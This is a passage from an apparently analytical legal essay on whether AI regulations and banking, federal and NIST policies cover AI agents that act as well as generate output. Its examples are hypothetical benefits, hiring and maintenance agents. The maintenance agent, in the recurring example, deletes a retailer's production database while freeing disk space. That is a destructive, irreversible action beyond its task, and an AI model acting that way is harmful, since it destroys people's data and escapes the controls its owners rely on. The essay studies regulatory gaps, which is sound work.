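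The duties in the earlier versions didn't depend on actions either. In both the 2024 draft and House Bill 1709, a system was high-risk if it made or influenced a "consequential decision", one with a significant effect on a person's access to things such as housing, employment or insurance. The maintenance agent would have been an AI system under both versions, but not a high-risk one, so removing "actions" from the threshold definition didn't relieve its owner of any duties. The 2025 act put a new definition in a different code rather than amending the 2023 definition.

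The draft and the bill are both worded less carefully than the company's argument requires. Both list technologies, from spell-checkers to databases, that aren't high-risk unless they make or influence a consequential decision. But a system that does neither isn't high-risk anyway, so the list excludes nothing.

One item on that list does separate talking from acting. It covers technology that "solely communicates in natural language" to inform people, make recommendations or answer questions. It wouldn't cover a customer service agent that also refunds orders. The drafters evidently knew that some systems only talk, but they put the distinction in the test for high-risk systems and not in the definition of AI.

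### Definitions of generated content

Some US laws define generative AI separately, by the kind of material a system produces. The 2024 Texas draft, for example, covered models that generate "derived synthetic content" such as images, videos, audio and text. California's generative AI laws use a similar definition.

The language model in the maintenance agent meets such a definition because it can generate text, whether or not it has a tool for deleting files. A duty to label synthetic content or to describe the model's training data might then apply, but neither would address the loss of the database. A deleted file isn't content, and the Texas wording covers "models", while the whole system carried out the deletion. Nearly every current agent contains a model that satisfies this definition, but of all the wordings in use, it has the least to do with what an agent does.

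### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term as the technologies that section 9401(3) already covers. That is much broader than the technology industry's usual meaning, a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. For a federal agency, the maintenance agent is now "Super Intelligence" for the same reasons that it was artificial intelligence before, and so is a program that scores loan applications.

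The order changes the terms agencies use but not the law. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless Congress or an agency changes them. Dickey's *AI by any other name*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, also describes the legal definitions as unchanged for now.

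That could change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Wiley Rein adds that the proposal is to include possible changes to the statutory definition of AI, along with amendments to other federal laws. The 60 days ended in late November, but Giella's report of 6 December still gives section 9401(3) as the meaning of the term.

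A new federal definition could remove the doubts about human-defined objectives and options for action, but it could also create a larger gap in coverage. If Congress defined "Super Intelligence" by its usual meaning, the definition would exclude most agents now in use, including ones that can do serious damage. An agent can delete a production database without superhuman ability if it has a tool for deleting files and permission to use it. Congress may not adopt the term at all. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu of California as guaranteeing that from next year Congress won't call AI "SI", except for models at or near actual superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

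## Do laws on automated decisions cover agents that act?

Laws on automated decisions give people rights when software affects their job, loan or benefits, and many of them apply whether or not the software counts as AI. They are usually written for programs that score an applicant for somebody else to accept or refuse, so they regulate information that feeds a decision about a person. An agent may act without scoring anyone, as the benefits agent does when it closes a file and the payments stop. The dispute about "output" made little difference to whether an agent is an AI system, but here it can determine whether the claimant has any rights under these laws.

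Colorado's new act is the best test of this because its definitions mention both information and actions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a broader 2024 AI act that never took effect. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

### Colorado's definitions

The act calls automated decision-making technology ADMT. The duties apply only to "covered ADMT", meaning technology whose part in a "consequential decision" is large enough to "materially influence" it. Each of these terms has its own definition.

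| Term | What the definition requires |
|---|---|
| ADMT | Technology that processes personal data and generates output, including "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores, or other information", used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, judgment or determination about an individual |
| Consequential decision | A "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to one of seven fields, such as employment, lending or public benefits |
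| Materially influence | An output is more than a trivial factor in making the consequential decision, and it affects the outcome |

The word "action" appears in the definition of a consequential decision but not in the definition of ADMT, where output serves only a "decision, judgment, or determination". A lawyer for an agent's owner would argue that the legislature left the word out deliberately. But the phrase "decision, determination, or action" was already in the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the March draft behind the bill, so the mismatch may exist only because nobody compared two stock phrases.

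Colorado's definition of ADMT doesn't mention AI or inference. A plain script that closes every file with a missing document "uses computation" as an agent does, so Colorado's law could cover the script, while the EU AI Act would not.

Some of the exclusions cover only software that doesn't act. A tool isn't ADMT if a person uses it "solely" to summarise, draft, route or present information for human review. The act also excludes software that answers consumers' questions in natural language, if it isn't intended for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. The law firm ZwillGen says in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) that this will exclude most general-purpose chatbots. An agent that closes files does more than present information or answer questions, so neither exclusion covers it.

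### The benefits agent in Colorado

Suppose that the benefits office is in Colorado. The argument that the act covers its agent goes like this.

1. The agent reads claimants' files, so it processes personal data.
2. It generates a tool call that names a case and gives the reason "incomplete file". The call is output, and it is either a classification of the file or "other information".
3. The runtime carries out the call. This ends a person's payments, so it is an "action" that relates to access to public benefits.
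4. Nobody considered anything else, so the call was more than a trivial factor, and it affected the outcome.

The engineers' point that a model only generates text helps the claimant in Colorado, though under other definitions it counts against treating a deletion as an output. Colorado's act requires both information and a decision or action. In the agent cycle, the call is the information and the closing is the action, so the closing doesn't need to be an output.

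The office's best reply is that a tool call isn't a "factor" in anything. A factor is something a decision-maker weighs, and nobody weighed this call. It was the instruction to close the file, and an instruction that carries out a decision isn't a factor in it. The rest of the wording fits this reply. Predictions, rankings and scores all give somebody information about a person, and the list ends with "other information", which suggests that every item is of that kind. The verbs "guide" and "assist" also imply that there is somebody to guide or assist.

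The office could then cite the act's exclusions. The act excludes "clerical uses", as well as "narrow procedural tasks" that neither generate an inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision. It also excludes routine business processes such as scheduling, administrative routing and workflow management, and clearing a backlog sounds much like workflow management.

But that last exclusion covers only processes that don't "materially influence" matters such as eligibility, denial or access, and closing a file cuts off access to a benefit. The office might answer that "materially influence" is a defined term, under which an agent whose call isn't a factor in a decision doesn't materially influence anything, so the exclusion applies. This argument is circular, because it relies on the disputed reading of "factor" to show that there was no consequential decision for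 the call to be a factor in. A court could avoid the circularity by giving "materially influence" its ordinary meaning in the exclusion, since the act's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires".

The argument for coverage is better. The act refers to output that somebody uses to "make" a decision as well as to guide or assist one, and the word "make" would add little if a human always had to decide. Under the office's reading, an agent that recommended closures to a caseworker would fall under the act, but the office could take the agent outside the act by dismissing the caseworker. The official bill page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes the duty to explain as arising after the technology itself "makes a consequential decision". That summary isn't part of the statute, but it shows how the legislature's staff understood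 the bill.

A more serious doubt is whether the act covers public offices. The duties fall on a "deployer", which the act defines as a person "doing business in Colorado", and a public office could argue that paying benefits isn't doing business. The legislature listed public benefits among the seven fields, so it must have expected somebody in that field to have duties, but that could be a private contractor that runs a benefits programme for the state. If a court agreed with the office, the claimant would have no rights under the act, however broadly the court read "output".

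### Draft rules written for a human decision-maker

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules under the act by 1 January 2027. The office asked for comments in June in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). None of the document's questions about ADMT mentions agents.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) followed in August with two possible tests for material influence. Both contain the same presumption. An output counts as a material influence, unless the deployer proves otherwise, if it meets three conditions:

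- it concerns the individual
- the decision-maker reviews it, or it screens the data that the decision-maker sees
- it is consistent with the outcome

The benefits agent doesn't meet the condition about a decision-maker because there isn't one. The presumption therefore doesn't help a claimant when the software has done everything itself, although influence should then be easy to prove without it.

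The two tests differ on when a factor is too small to count. Under Standard 1, the factor must be "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and a deployer can help its case by showing that the decision-maker never viewed the output. On a literal reading, a fully automated office could always show this. Under Standard 2, a factor may be too small if other information, independent of the output, played a significantly larger role. When an agent acts alone, there is usually no such information.

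A revised draft of 6 October adopts Standard 2, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which supports Standard 2 because it gives more credit to human reviewers. But Standard 2 also has the smaller loophole for agents that work without reviewers.

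The Chamber still objects that the presumption treats agreement as proof of influence. A reviewer who studies the evidence and independently reaches the same result as the software would trigger it. This is a reasonable complaint about scoring tools, but it doesn't matter for an agent whose work nobody reviews. Crenshaw also asks for an exemption that could matter a great deal for agents. It would cover tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-off rules, because they "exercise no discretion of their own". The benefits office would say that its agent applies such a rule, since a missing document means a closed file. But the agent's language model has to work out which documents a claimant needed and whether a badly scanned page is one of them, which would involve some discretion if a person did it.

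The examples in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) support coverage more directly. They concern the letter that a deployer must send after a bad outcome. In one, a system that approves or denies home insurance claims is the "sole basis" for the decision. In another, a system sends a customer's credit card debt to collections. A third example is the sentence "Bank ABC closed your checking account." The Department evidently thinks that the act covers software that decides with no person involved. But it labels the sector examples as illustrative only, and it assumes, without giving an argument, that the systems in them are covered ADMT.

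If the act covers the benefits agent, then within thirty days of the closure the deployer must explain to the claimant the decision and the part the software played in it. Under the draft, if the outcome resulted from incomplete information, the deployer's letter must state this and specify what further information the deployer needs. A deployer that can't explain how its system influenced the decision doesn't comply. A log showing only that the agent called the tool `close_case` might not be enough, so the office would also need a record of which document the agent treated as missing.

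The claimant can then ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights do not keep the payments going in the meantime. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the deployer sixty days to fix the violation.

### The hiring and maintenance agents in Colorado

The hiring agent is an easy case because it ranks applicants, and the act lists rankings as outputs. The draft's employment examples include a system that selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. ZwillGen considers tools that filter out candidates before any human sees them "almost certainly in scope". Unlike the Texas AI act, this act also counts job applicants as consumers.

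Some of the agent's tasks would fall outside the act if separate agents did them. The exclusion for "routine scheduling" would apply to an agent that only books interviews, and the one for "communication of decisions" would apply to an agent that only emails rejections chosen by somebody else. Neither exclusion applies if the work affects who is selected. If the booking agent had forty slots for fifty shortlisted applicants and gave them to whoever answered first, it would be deciding who gets an interview, whatever its owner called the task. The combined hiring agent can't use the communication exclusion either, because its rejection email carries out its own choice.

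The maintenance agent meets part of the definition by deleting a customer database, because the draft rules define processing to include the "deletion, or modification of Personal Data". It still falls outside the definition because it generated nothing that anyone used to make a decision about an individual. Online retail also isn't one of the seven fields, and the act excludes activities relating to technologies for "system reliability", which may include freeing disk space on a server.

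Changing the owner to a bank removes only one of these obstacles. If the agent deleted a bank's database and customers couldn't use their accounts for a week, the deletion would affect access to a financial service, which is one of the seven fields. But an "action" has to be "about a consumer", and the deletion was about a file. The CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), comments from a technology trade association, questions whether outputs that concern no particular person can materially influence a decision. The draft's presumption applies only to outputs that pertain to the individual, so the attorney general would have to prove that these outputs had such an influence.

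A bank's agent that closes one customer's account is different, because the closure is an action about that customer. But if the agent closed it on suspicion of fraud, the bank could rely on another exclusion, for activities relating to fraud prevention technologies. Freezing accounts is an obvious job for an agent that acts quickly and alone, and Colorado's act excludes much of that work.

### What the 2024 act would have covered

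Senate Bill 24-205, the act that Colorado replaced, had a threshold definition of AI based on outputs, much like the one now in force in Texas. Its main duties applied to a "high-risk" system, one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision. Because of the word "makes", the benefits claimant would not have needed most of the argument above. A system that closed files on its own would have been making the decision, so nobody would have had to identify an output and show that it was a factor in something else.

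In one respect, the 2024 wording covered agents less well, because it defined a consequential decision only as a "decision" with a significant effect and didn't mention an "action". This would hardly have mattered for the benefits agent, which has to decide which files to close. The maintenance agent, however, would have been an AI system but not a high-risk one.

The new test covers fewer cases when a person makes the final decision. ZwillGen explains that under the old test, an output that helped with a decision needed only to be "capable of altering" the outcome, but now the output must actually affect the outcome. If a manager reads the hiring agent's ranking and then interviews the candidates she had already picked, the old act might have applied, but the new one probably doesn't.

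The duties changed more than the scope did. The 2024 act would have required the agent's owner to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year. The new act replaced these duties with notices, explanations and review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Before the benefits agent closed hundreds of files, an impact assessment might have revealed that it treats badly scanned pages as missing documents, whereas an explanation comes only after the files are closed.

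A lawsuit could still delay the new act. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and that the court barred the attorney general from enforcing that act or any replacement until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the new act's start date as 1 January.

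### California and Texas: is a human still deciding?

California's privacy regulations on ADMT also apply from 1 January 2027. Their test is whether the technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

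- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

This test suits agents much better than one based on whether an output was a factor in a decision. The more an agent does by itself, the more clearly it replaces a human, so its owner can't avoid the regulations by pointing out that nobody weighed its output. For example, a lender's agent might close every loan application that lacks a payslip. The agent doesn't score applicants, but it denies loans that an employee would otherwise have considered, and the regulations cover lending.

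The test also gives a sensible result when a manager clicks "approve" on forty of the hiring agent's rejections without reading them. She has the authority to change the decisions but hasn't analysed anything, so the employer is still using ADMT. If she studies the applications properly, the regulations don't apply to the agent. Colorado has no such cut-off. Its definition of material influence doesn't address the human's role, as the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) notes, so careful review only gives the employer evidence that the output had little influence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) complains that Colorado's definitions are broader than California's, which is true for agents under close supervision.

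The California regulations wouldn't cover the benefits office, however its agent worked, because they bind only businesses above certain sizes, such as those with about $28 million in annual revenue, and public benefits aren't among the covered fields. The regulations may require the employer with the hiring agent to let applicants opt out of the technology or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for technology used "solely to assess ability to perform", provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An agent that also sends the rejections probably isn't used solely to assess applicants.

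The older Colorado Privacy Act distinguishes more levels of human involvement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, people can opt out of profiling for certain important decisions if the processing is solely automated or a human merely reviews it, but a company can refuse the request if a human is more closely involved. These rules apply only to profiling, and an agent that only looks for missing documents may not be profiling anyone.

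A 2023 Texas law that also defined AI by its actions drew the clearest line between systems that make decisions and systems that support them. In the wording Public.Law records for June 2024, an "automated decision system" is an algorithm that uses data-based analytics to make or support governmental decisions. The law defines an "automated final decision system", which makes final decisions without a human, and an "automated support decision system", which provides information for a human who makes the final decision.

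Under the Texas definitions, the benefits agent is a final decision system because no one decides after it does. If it only listed incomplete files for a caseworker, it would be a support system. Colorado uses one phrase for both kinds of system, and most of the difficulty with "factor" comes from applying language that suits a support system to software that decides by itself. But the Texas definitions covered only government decisions and helped the state study its own use of AI, so they gave a claimant no right to an explanation or a review.

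### Laws that require a "simplified output"

Two other definitions fit agents less well. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. It covers a computational process that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", which an employer uses to substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions. California's Government Code uses almost the same phrase for automated decision systems in state agencies. Such a system is "high-risk" if the decisions it assists or replaces have a legal or similarly significant effect.

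"Including" means the list only gives examples, but the word "simplified" makes it harder to apply the definition to actions. An output is simplified if it reduces a complicated matter to something short, as a score of 82 reduces a CV. Sending an email or closing a file doesn't obviously do that. Someone defending the benefits agent could argue that it issues only instructions to a records system, not simplified output.

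The instructions arguably contain a classification. An agent that closes some files and leaves others open has sorted them into two groups, and the reason "incomplete file" is a short label for a long document. The city's rules support this reading, because they describe a simplified output as a prediction or classification and give a recommendation on whether to interview a candidate as one example. So a hiring agent that never ranked anybody, but took applications one at a time and either rejected the applicant or booked an interview, would still be classifying them. This seems the better reading, though it relies on a sorting that the agent never writes down.

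New York's main duty works surprisingly well for such an agent. An employer can't use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides the number in each group who move forward by the number who applied, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the agent books interviews for 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. The auditor can calculate this from the agent's actions without any scores, even though the law defines a covered tool by the information it produces.

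Less is at stake for the Californian agencies. The state's technology department has to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, and including the benefits agent would only add an entry to it. The maintenance agent falls outside both texts because choosing which files to keep or delete is neither an employment decision nor a decision about somebody's rights.

### How far a court may stretch "decision"

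European data protection law shows that a court can read "decision" broadly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Even under these exceptions people keep some protection, which for contracts and consent includes the right to contest the decision and have a human review it.

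The Court of Justice interpreted the article in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the case about a German credit agency's score and a refused loan. When the applicant asked the agency, SCHUFA, how it calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms and maintained that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA had made no decision to explain, and the lender that had made the decision didn't know how the score was calculated.

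The Court ruled against SCHUFA. It noted that the GDPR doesn't define "decision" and that the recital explaining Article 22 says a decision "may include a measure". It therefore read the term broadly, to cover several kinds of act that affect a person, including calculating a score if the lender relied heavily on it. The Court said a narrower reading would leave a "lacuna in legal protection", because SCHUFA could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that SCHUFA had the relevant knowledge.

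Covering the benefits agent doesn't require such a generous reading, because "measure" is a natural word for stopping somebody's payments and no human takes part. The agent doesn't have to profile the claimant either. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence, which are automated decisions even if no one profiles the driver. The guidelines also list the denial of a social benefit among legal effects. The office's best defence would be that a law authorises the automatic closures, but that law would have to contain safeguards for claimants.

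*SCHUFA* is more useful against the argument that a person or another program took the final step. A hiring agent's ranking can itself be the decision if the manager who approved the rejections relied heavily on it. The Court disregarded a division of work between two companies, and it would have less reason to respect one between two programs in the same office, such as an agent that only generates text and records software that closes the file.

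An American court doesn't have to follow any of this, and the Colorado act defines terms that the GDPR leaves undefined. A judge choosing between two readings of "factor" could still find the reasoning persuasive, because the office's reading would create the same kind of gap. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The proposal keeps the word "decision", so *SCHUFA* would remain relevant.

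Even if a court reads "decision" broadly, a person must be subject to it. In *SCHUFA* the Court attributed the decision to the agency rather than the lender, but either way it concerned the same applicant and the same loan. The maintenance agent's choice of a file affected every customer in the database, but it would be odd to say that they were "subject to" a decision about disk space. For most of them, losing an order history also isn't comparable to a legal effect.

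The remedy, human review, would fit just as badly. A human who reviews a closed case at a claimant's request can reopen it. If thousands of customers asked for a review of the deletion, the retailer would no doubt agree that it was a mistake, but their records would still be gone.

The GDPR deals with that loss under a different rule, which defines a personal data breach to include the accidental destruction of personal data. A company must report a breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The retailer's duty depends on what happened to the data, regardless of whether the agent decided anything or whether the deletion was an output.

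## Do institutional policies cover agents?

Banks, government agencies and universities often follow AI rules that no legislature has passed, such as a supervisor's guidance, a budget office's memorandum or an employer's own policy. Whoever writes these rules can include or exclude agents by adding a single sentence. Three US banking regulators excluded agents this way in April 2026.

### The banking guidance of April 2026

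Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes how banks should test and oversee these models. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

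The guidance defines a "model" as a complex technique that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on these theories. A footnote says that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance".

The footnote excludes agents by name, so it doesn't show that a definition written around outputs would exclude systems that act. It also excludes generative AI, including a chatbot that drafts letters and never interacts with another system, so the regulators weren't separating outputs from actions. The only reason they gave was that the technology is new and changing fast.

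It is unclear whether the definition would have excluded agents without the footnote. A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and a probability is a quantitative estimate. But a tool call that orders a refund doesn't estimate anything, and most bankers would find it odd to call it an estimate. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to large language models was slowing their careful use. That suggests at least some banks thought the guidance covered such models, and the footnote may have been needed to exclude them.

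The exclusion doesn't remove everything an agent uses. Suppose a bank's lending agent reads applications, gets a credit score from an older statistical model and refuses anyone below a cut-off.

| Part of the lending agent | Does the guidance apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads applications and generates tool calls | No | The footnote excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Credit-scoring model that the agent calls | Yes | It turns data into a quantitative estimate |
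| Runtime that carries out the calls | No | It is ordinary software with no statistical theory behind it |
| Fixed cut-off score | Unclear | It is a simple rule, but someone may have used statistics to choose it |

The bank should therefore still test the scoring model, and it has some reason to examine how the agent uses the score. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model can carry high risk if somebody misapplies it, and that using a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty. An agent would be doing this if it used a score designed for credit cards to refuse mortgages.

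### What banks are still expected to do

The same footnote says that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to guide its choice of controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The bank still has to decide how to control its agents, but without a standard method.

The exclusion also matters less than it would in a binding rule, because the guidance is unenforceable and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, US regulators' general standard for dangerous conduct by banks. The guidance doesn't address what happens when an agent causes the damage, but excluding agents from it doesn't change whether a bank's practice is unsafe.

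American Banker warns banks not to treat the exclusion as relief, because examiners will still ask how they monitor and test their agents. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) supports this warning, citing a June Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many that are too small to be the main audience for the federal guidance.

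The opinion piece goes too far in saying the guidance gives no indication of what replaces the old expectations, since the footnote refers banks to their existing governance. Its concern about networks of agents is more convincing. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, a validator and performance thresholds. When one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake can pass through several agents before anyone notices, and it may be hard to tell which owner is responsible.

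In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators also said they planned to ask the industry for information "in the near future", particularly about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. That request doesn't seem to have appeared. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which lists notices through 2 December, doesn't include it. The list does include a September request for comment on how banks manage outside suppliers, but that concerns different guidance.

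### The examiners' framework of November 2026

The OCC then announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November. The bulletin's title comes from the president's order that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". In the framework, the OCC (2026) explains that the document applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles already apply to the rest.

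The framework takes its definition from section 9401(3), the federal definition, which lists only predictions, recommendations and decisions. A bank could raise the familiar objections about human-defined objectives and "options for information or action", but they would help it little. The framework mentions agents throughout, so it would be strange to read its definition as excluding them.

The framework refers to both outputs and actions. Examiners are to consider which actions an agent "is permitted to execute", and what follows if its "output or action is not fit for purpose". The second phrase could support the argument that "output" alone doesn't include actions, since "or action" would otherwise be redundant, but a working document for examiners is weak evidence for that.

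The choice of risk test matters more than the definition. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system, more than by technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

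The example makes sense as a statement about risk, but it fits the framework's definition badly. Section 9401(3) describes AI systems as using "model inference", and a simple rules-based agent may not infer anything. A strict reading might therefore exclude the system that the OCC chose to illustrate a serious risk. An examiner is unlikely to ignore software that can move money just because it falls outside the definition, but a lawyer for the bank could point out the mismatch.

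A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), shows how the framework would apply to an agent in practice. Before deploying one, a bank may record:

- what it is designed to do and what it isn't
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access
- what actions it could take
- when a human must review its work or suspend it

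The maintenance agent deleted a retailer's production database while freeing disk space. If a bank ran that agent, this record would have to mention its tool for deleting files. The factors for assessing risk include whether an action is reversible and how wide the agent's permissions are. A bank that considered either would probably ask whether the agent needed access to live files. The bank could also require a person to approve each deletion before the runtime carried it out, which the framework calls "human-in-the-loop" control.

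The bank does not have to do any of this. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks, and almost every item in its summary uses the word "may". Still, a bank that knows what examiners may ask has a reason to prepare an answer.

### Other banking rules that don't depend on the definition

An agent that the model guidance doesn't cover is still subject to the rest of banking law. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a guide for internal auditors, gives three examples. Data security standards apply to a tool that handles private customer information. Guidance on outside suppliers applies if a vendor provides the tool. Regulation B, the federal rule against discrimination in lending, applies to a credit decision whatever software was used to make it.

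Regulation B suits agents well. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and Regulatory Council notes that using a complicated model doesn't excuse the lender from this. The duty arises from the refusal, which is the lender's own act, so nobody has to decide whether the agent produced an output or took an action. If the lending agent refused an applicant because it misread a badly scanned payslip, the lender couldn't just cite insufficient income, because that wasn't the actual reason.

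The data security standards would matter more for the maintenance agent. They apply to a bank because it holds customer records, so they would apply to a server whether an agent cleans it or an engineer does it by hand. The retailer in the original example isn't a bank, so other rules would have to cover it.

Regulatory Council is most concerned about a tool that a bank marks as outside the model guidance and then leaves with no owner in operational risk, no vendor check and no recorded approval. Its guide recommends auditing what the tool is used for and ignoring the label. This is sensible for agents, especially because the footnote doesn't define "agentic" and vendors use the word loosely.

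### Federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to set rules for how federal agencies use AI. The memorandum adopts the older federal definition of AI in section 238(g), which explicitly includes software agents, so agents clearly count as AI under it.

The harder question is whether a use is "high-impact". Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, including effects on people's access to government services. For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

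Suppose the benefits agent, which closes files with a missing document, works for a federal agency. Its tool call is an output and the closing is an action, so the argument for coverage resembles the one under Colorado's act. The test seems to be met, because the agent's finding that a document was missing ended the claimant's payments and nobody else looked at the file. The agency could reply that the principal basis for each closing was its own policy that incomplete files must close, and that the agent only applied the policy. But the policy doesn't identify any particular file. The test would also be met if a caseworker closed the files while relying mainly on a list from the agent, so the agency couldn't escape the duties by having a person close them.

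The memorandum's test is wider than Colorado's in one respect, because an action doesn't have to be about a particular person as long as it has a significant effect of the right kind. If a federal maintenance agent deleted the database that an agency uses to pay benefits, the loss could affect thousands of people's access to a government service, and the agent's call would be the only basis for the deletion.

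But agencies need to classify a use before anything goes wrong. An official who reads "frees disk space" in a list of AI projects has no obvious reason to call it high-impact. The official would have to ask what the agent can delete. The OCC's framework suggests that kind of question, but a test about the basis for decisions doesn't.

### The NIST framework

Many organisations writing their own AI policies can draw on the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The framework's definition covers any engineered or machine-based system that can pursue given objectives by generating "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions", if those outputs influence a real or virtual environment.

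NIST adapted this definition from the OECD's 2019 version and an international technical standard. Ten months before the OECD revised its text, NIST added "such as" to make the listed outputs examples, and dropped "human-defined". The maintenance agent is therefore an AI system under NIST's definition for the same reasons as under the OECD's 2023 definition.

As under the OECD's text, it is debatable whether the deletion is also an output. This matters little in practice, because some of NIST's recommendations concern results. For example, NIST recommends that organisations have a way to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Losing the production database is such an outcome, although switching off the agent afterwards wouldn't restore the data.

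### The maintenance agent under three kinds of policy

An organisation can write its policy around generated content, an OECD-style definition of AI, or agents themselves. The retailer's engineers would face different rules under each. The clauses below are invented for comparison.

| Kind of policy | Invented clause | What it means for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Staff must review text, images and code from AI tools before using them | Covers the agent's text, but says nothing direct about deleting files |
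| OECD-style definition | Staff must register every AI system and assess its risks | Covers the agent, and helps if the assessment asks about permissions |
| Separate rules for agents | An agent must have its own account, and a person must approve deletions from live systems | Covers the deletion itself |

Read literally, the clause on generated content would require an engineer to review every tool call, because a tool call is text that an AI tool generates. The runtime uses that text at once, so requiring review would prohibit the agent from working alone. The author was more likely thinking of reports and marketing copy, and an engineer who had never heard of tool calls wouldn't expect the clause to apply. If the retailer wants the clause to control deletions, it should write that into the clause.

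The guidance for Australian public agencies, which adopts the OECD's definition, is an example of the second approach to scope. Such a policy avoids the argument about whether an agent is AI, but its value depends on the questions that follow. If a form covers only bias and the accuracy of generated text, someone could complete it correctly for the maintenance agent without mentioning that the agent can delete a database.

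The OCC's framework comes closest to the third approach, although it guides examiners and doesn't bind banks. It covers permissions, systems and actions, so applying it would expose the danger before the agent ran. The weakness of such rules is that somebody must decide what counts as an agent. An engineer could call the maintenance agent a "clean-up assistant" and skip the approval. Applying the rule to any software that can delete live files would avoid this, but it would also cover an ordinary deletion script, perhaps rightly, since the script could destroy the same database.

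### Ordinary rules on accounts and security

Even a retailer with no AI policy probably has rules about who may delete files from a production server. An AI agent can't delete anything there without an account that has the right permissions. If the company's security rules bar routine clean-up jobs from live databases, engineers who give an agent that access for such a job break the rules, whether or not the agent counts as AI or a deletion counts as an output. A rule requiring regular backups would help even more, because it would limit the damage no matter who or what deleted the files.

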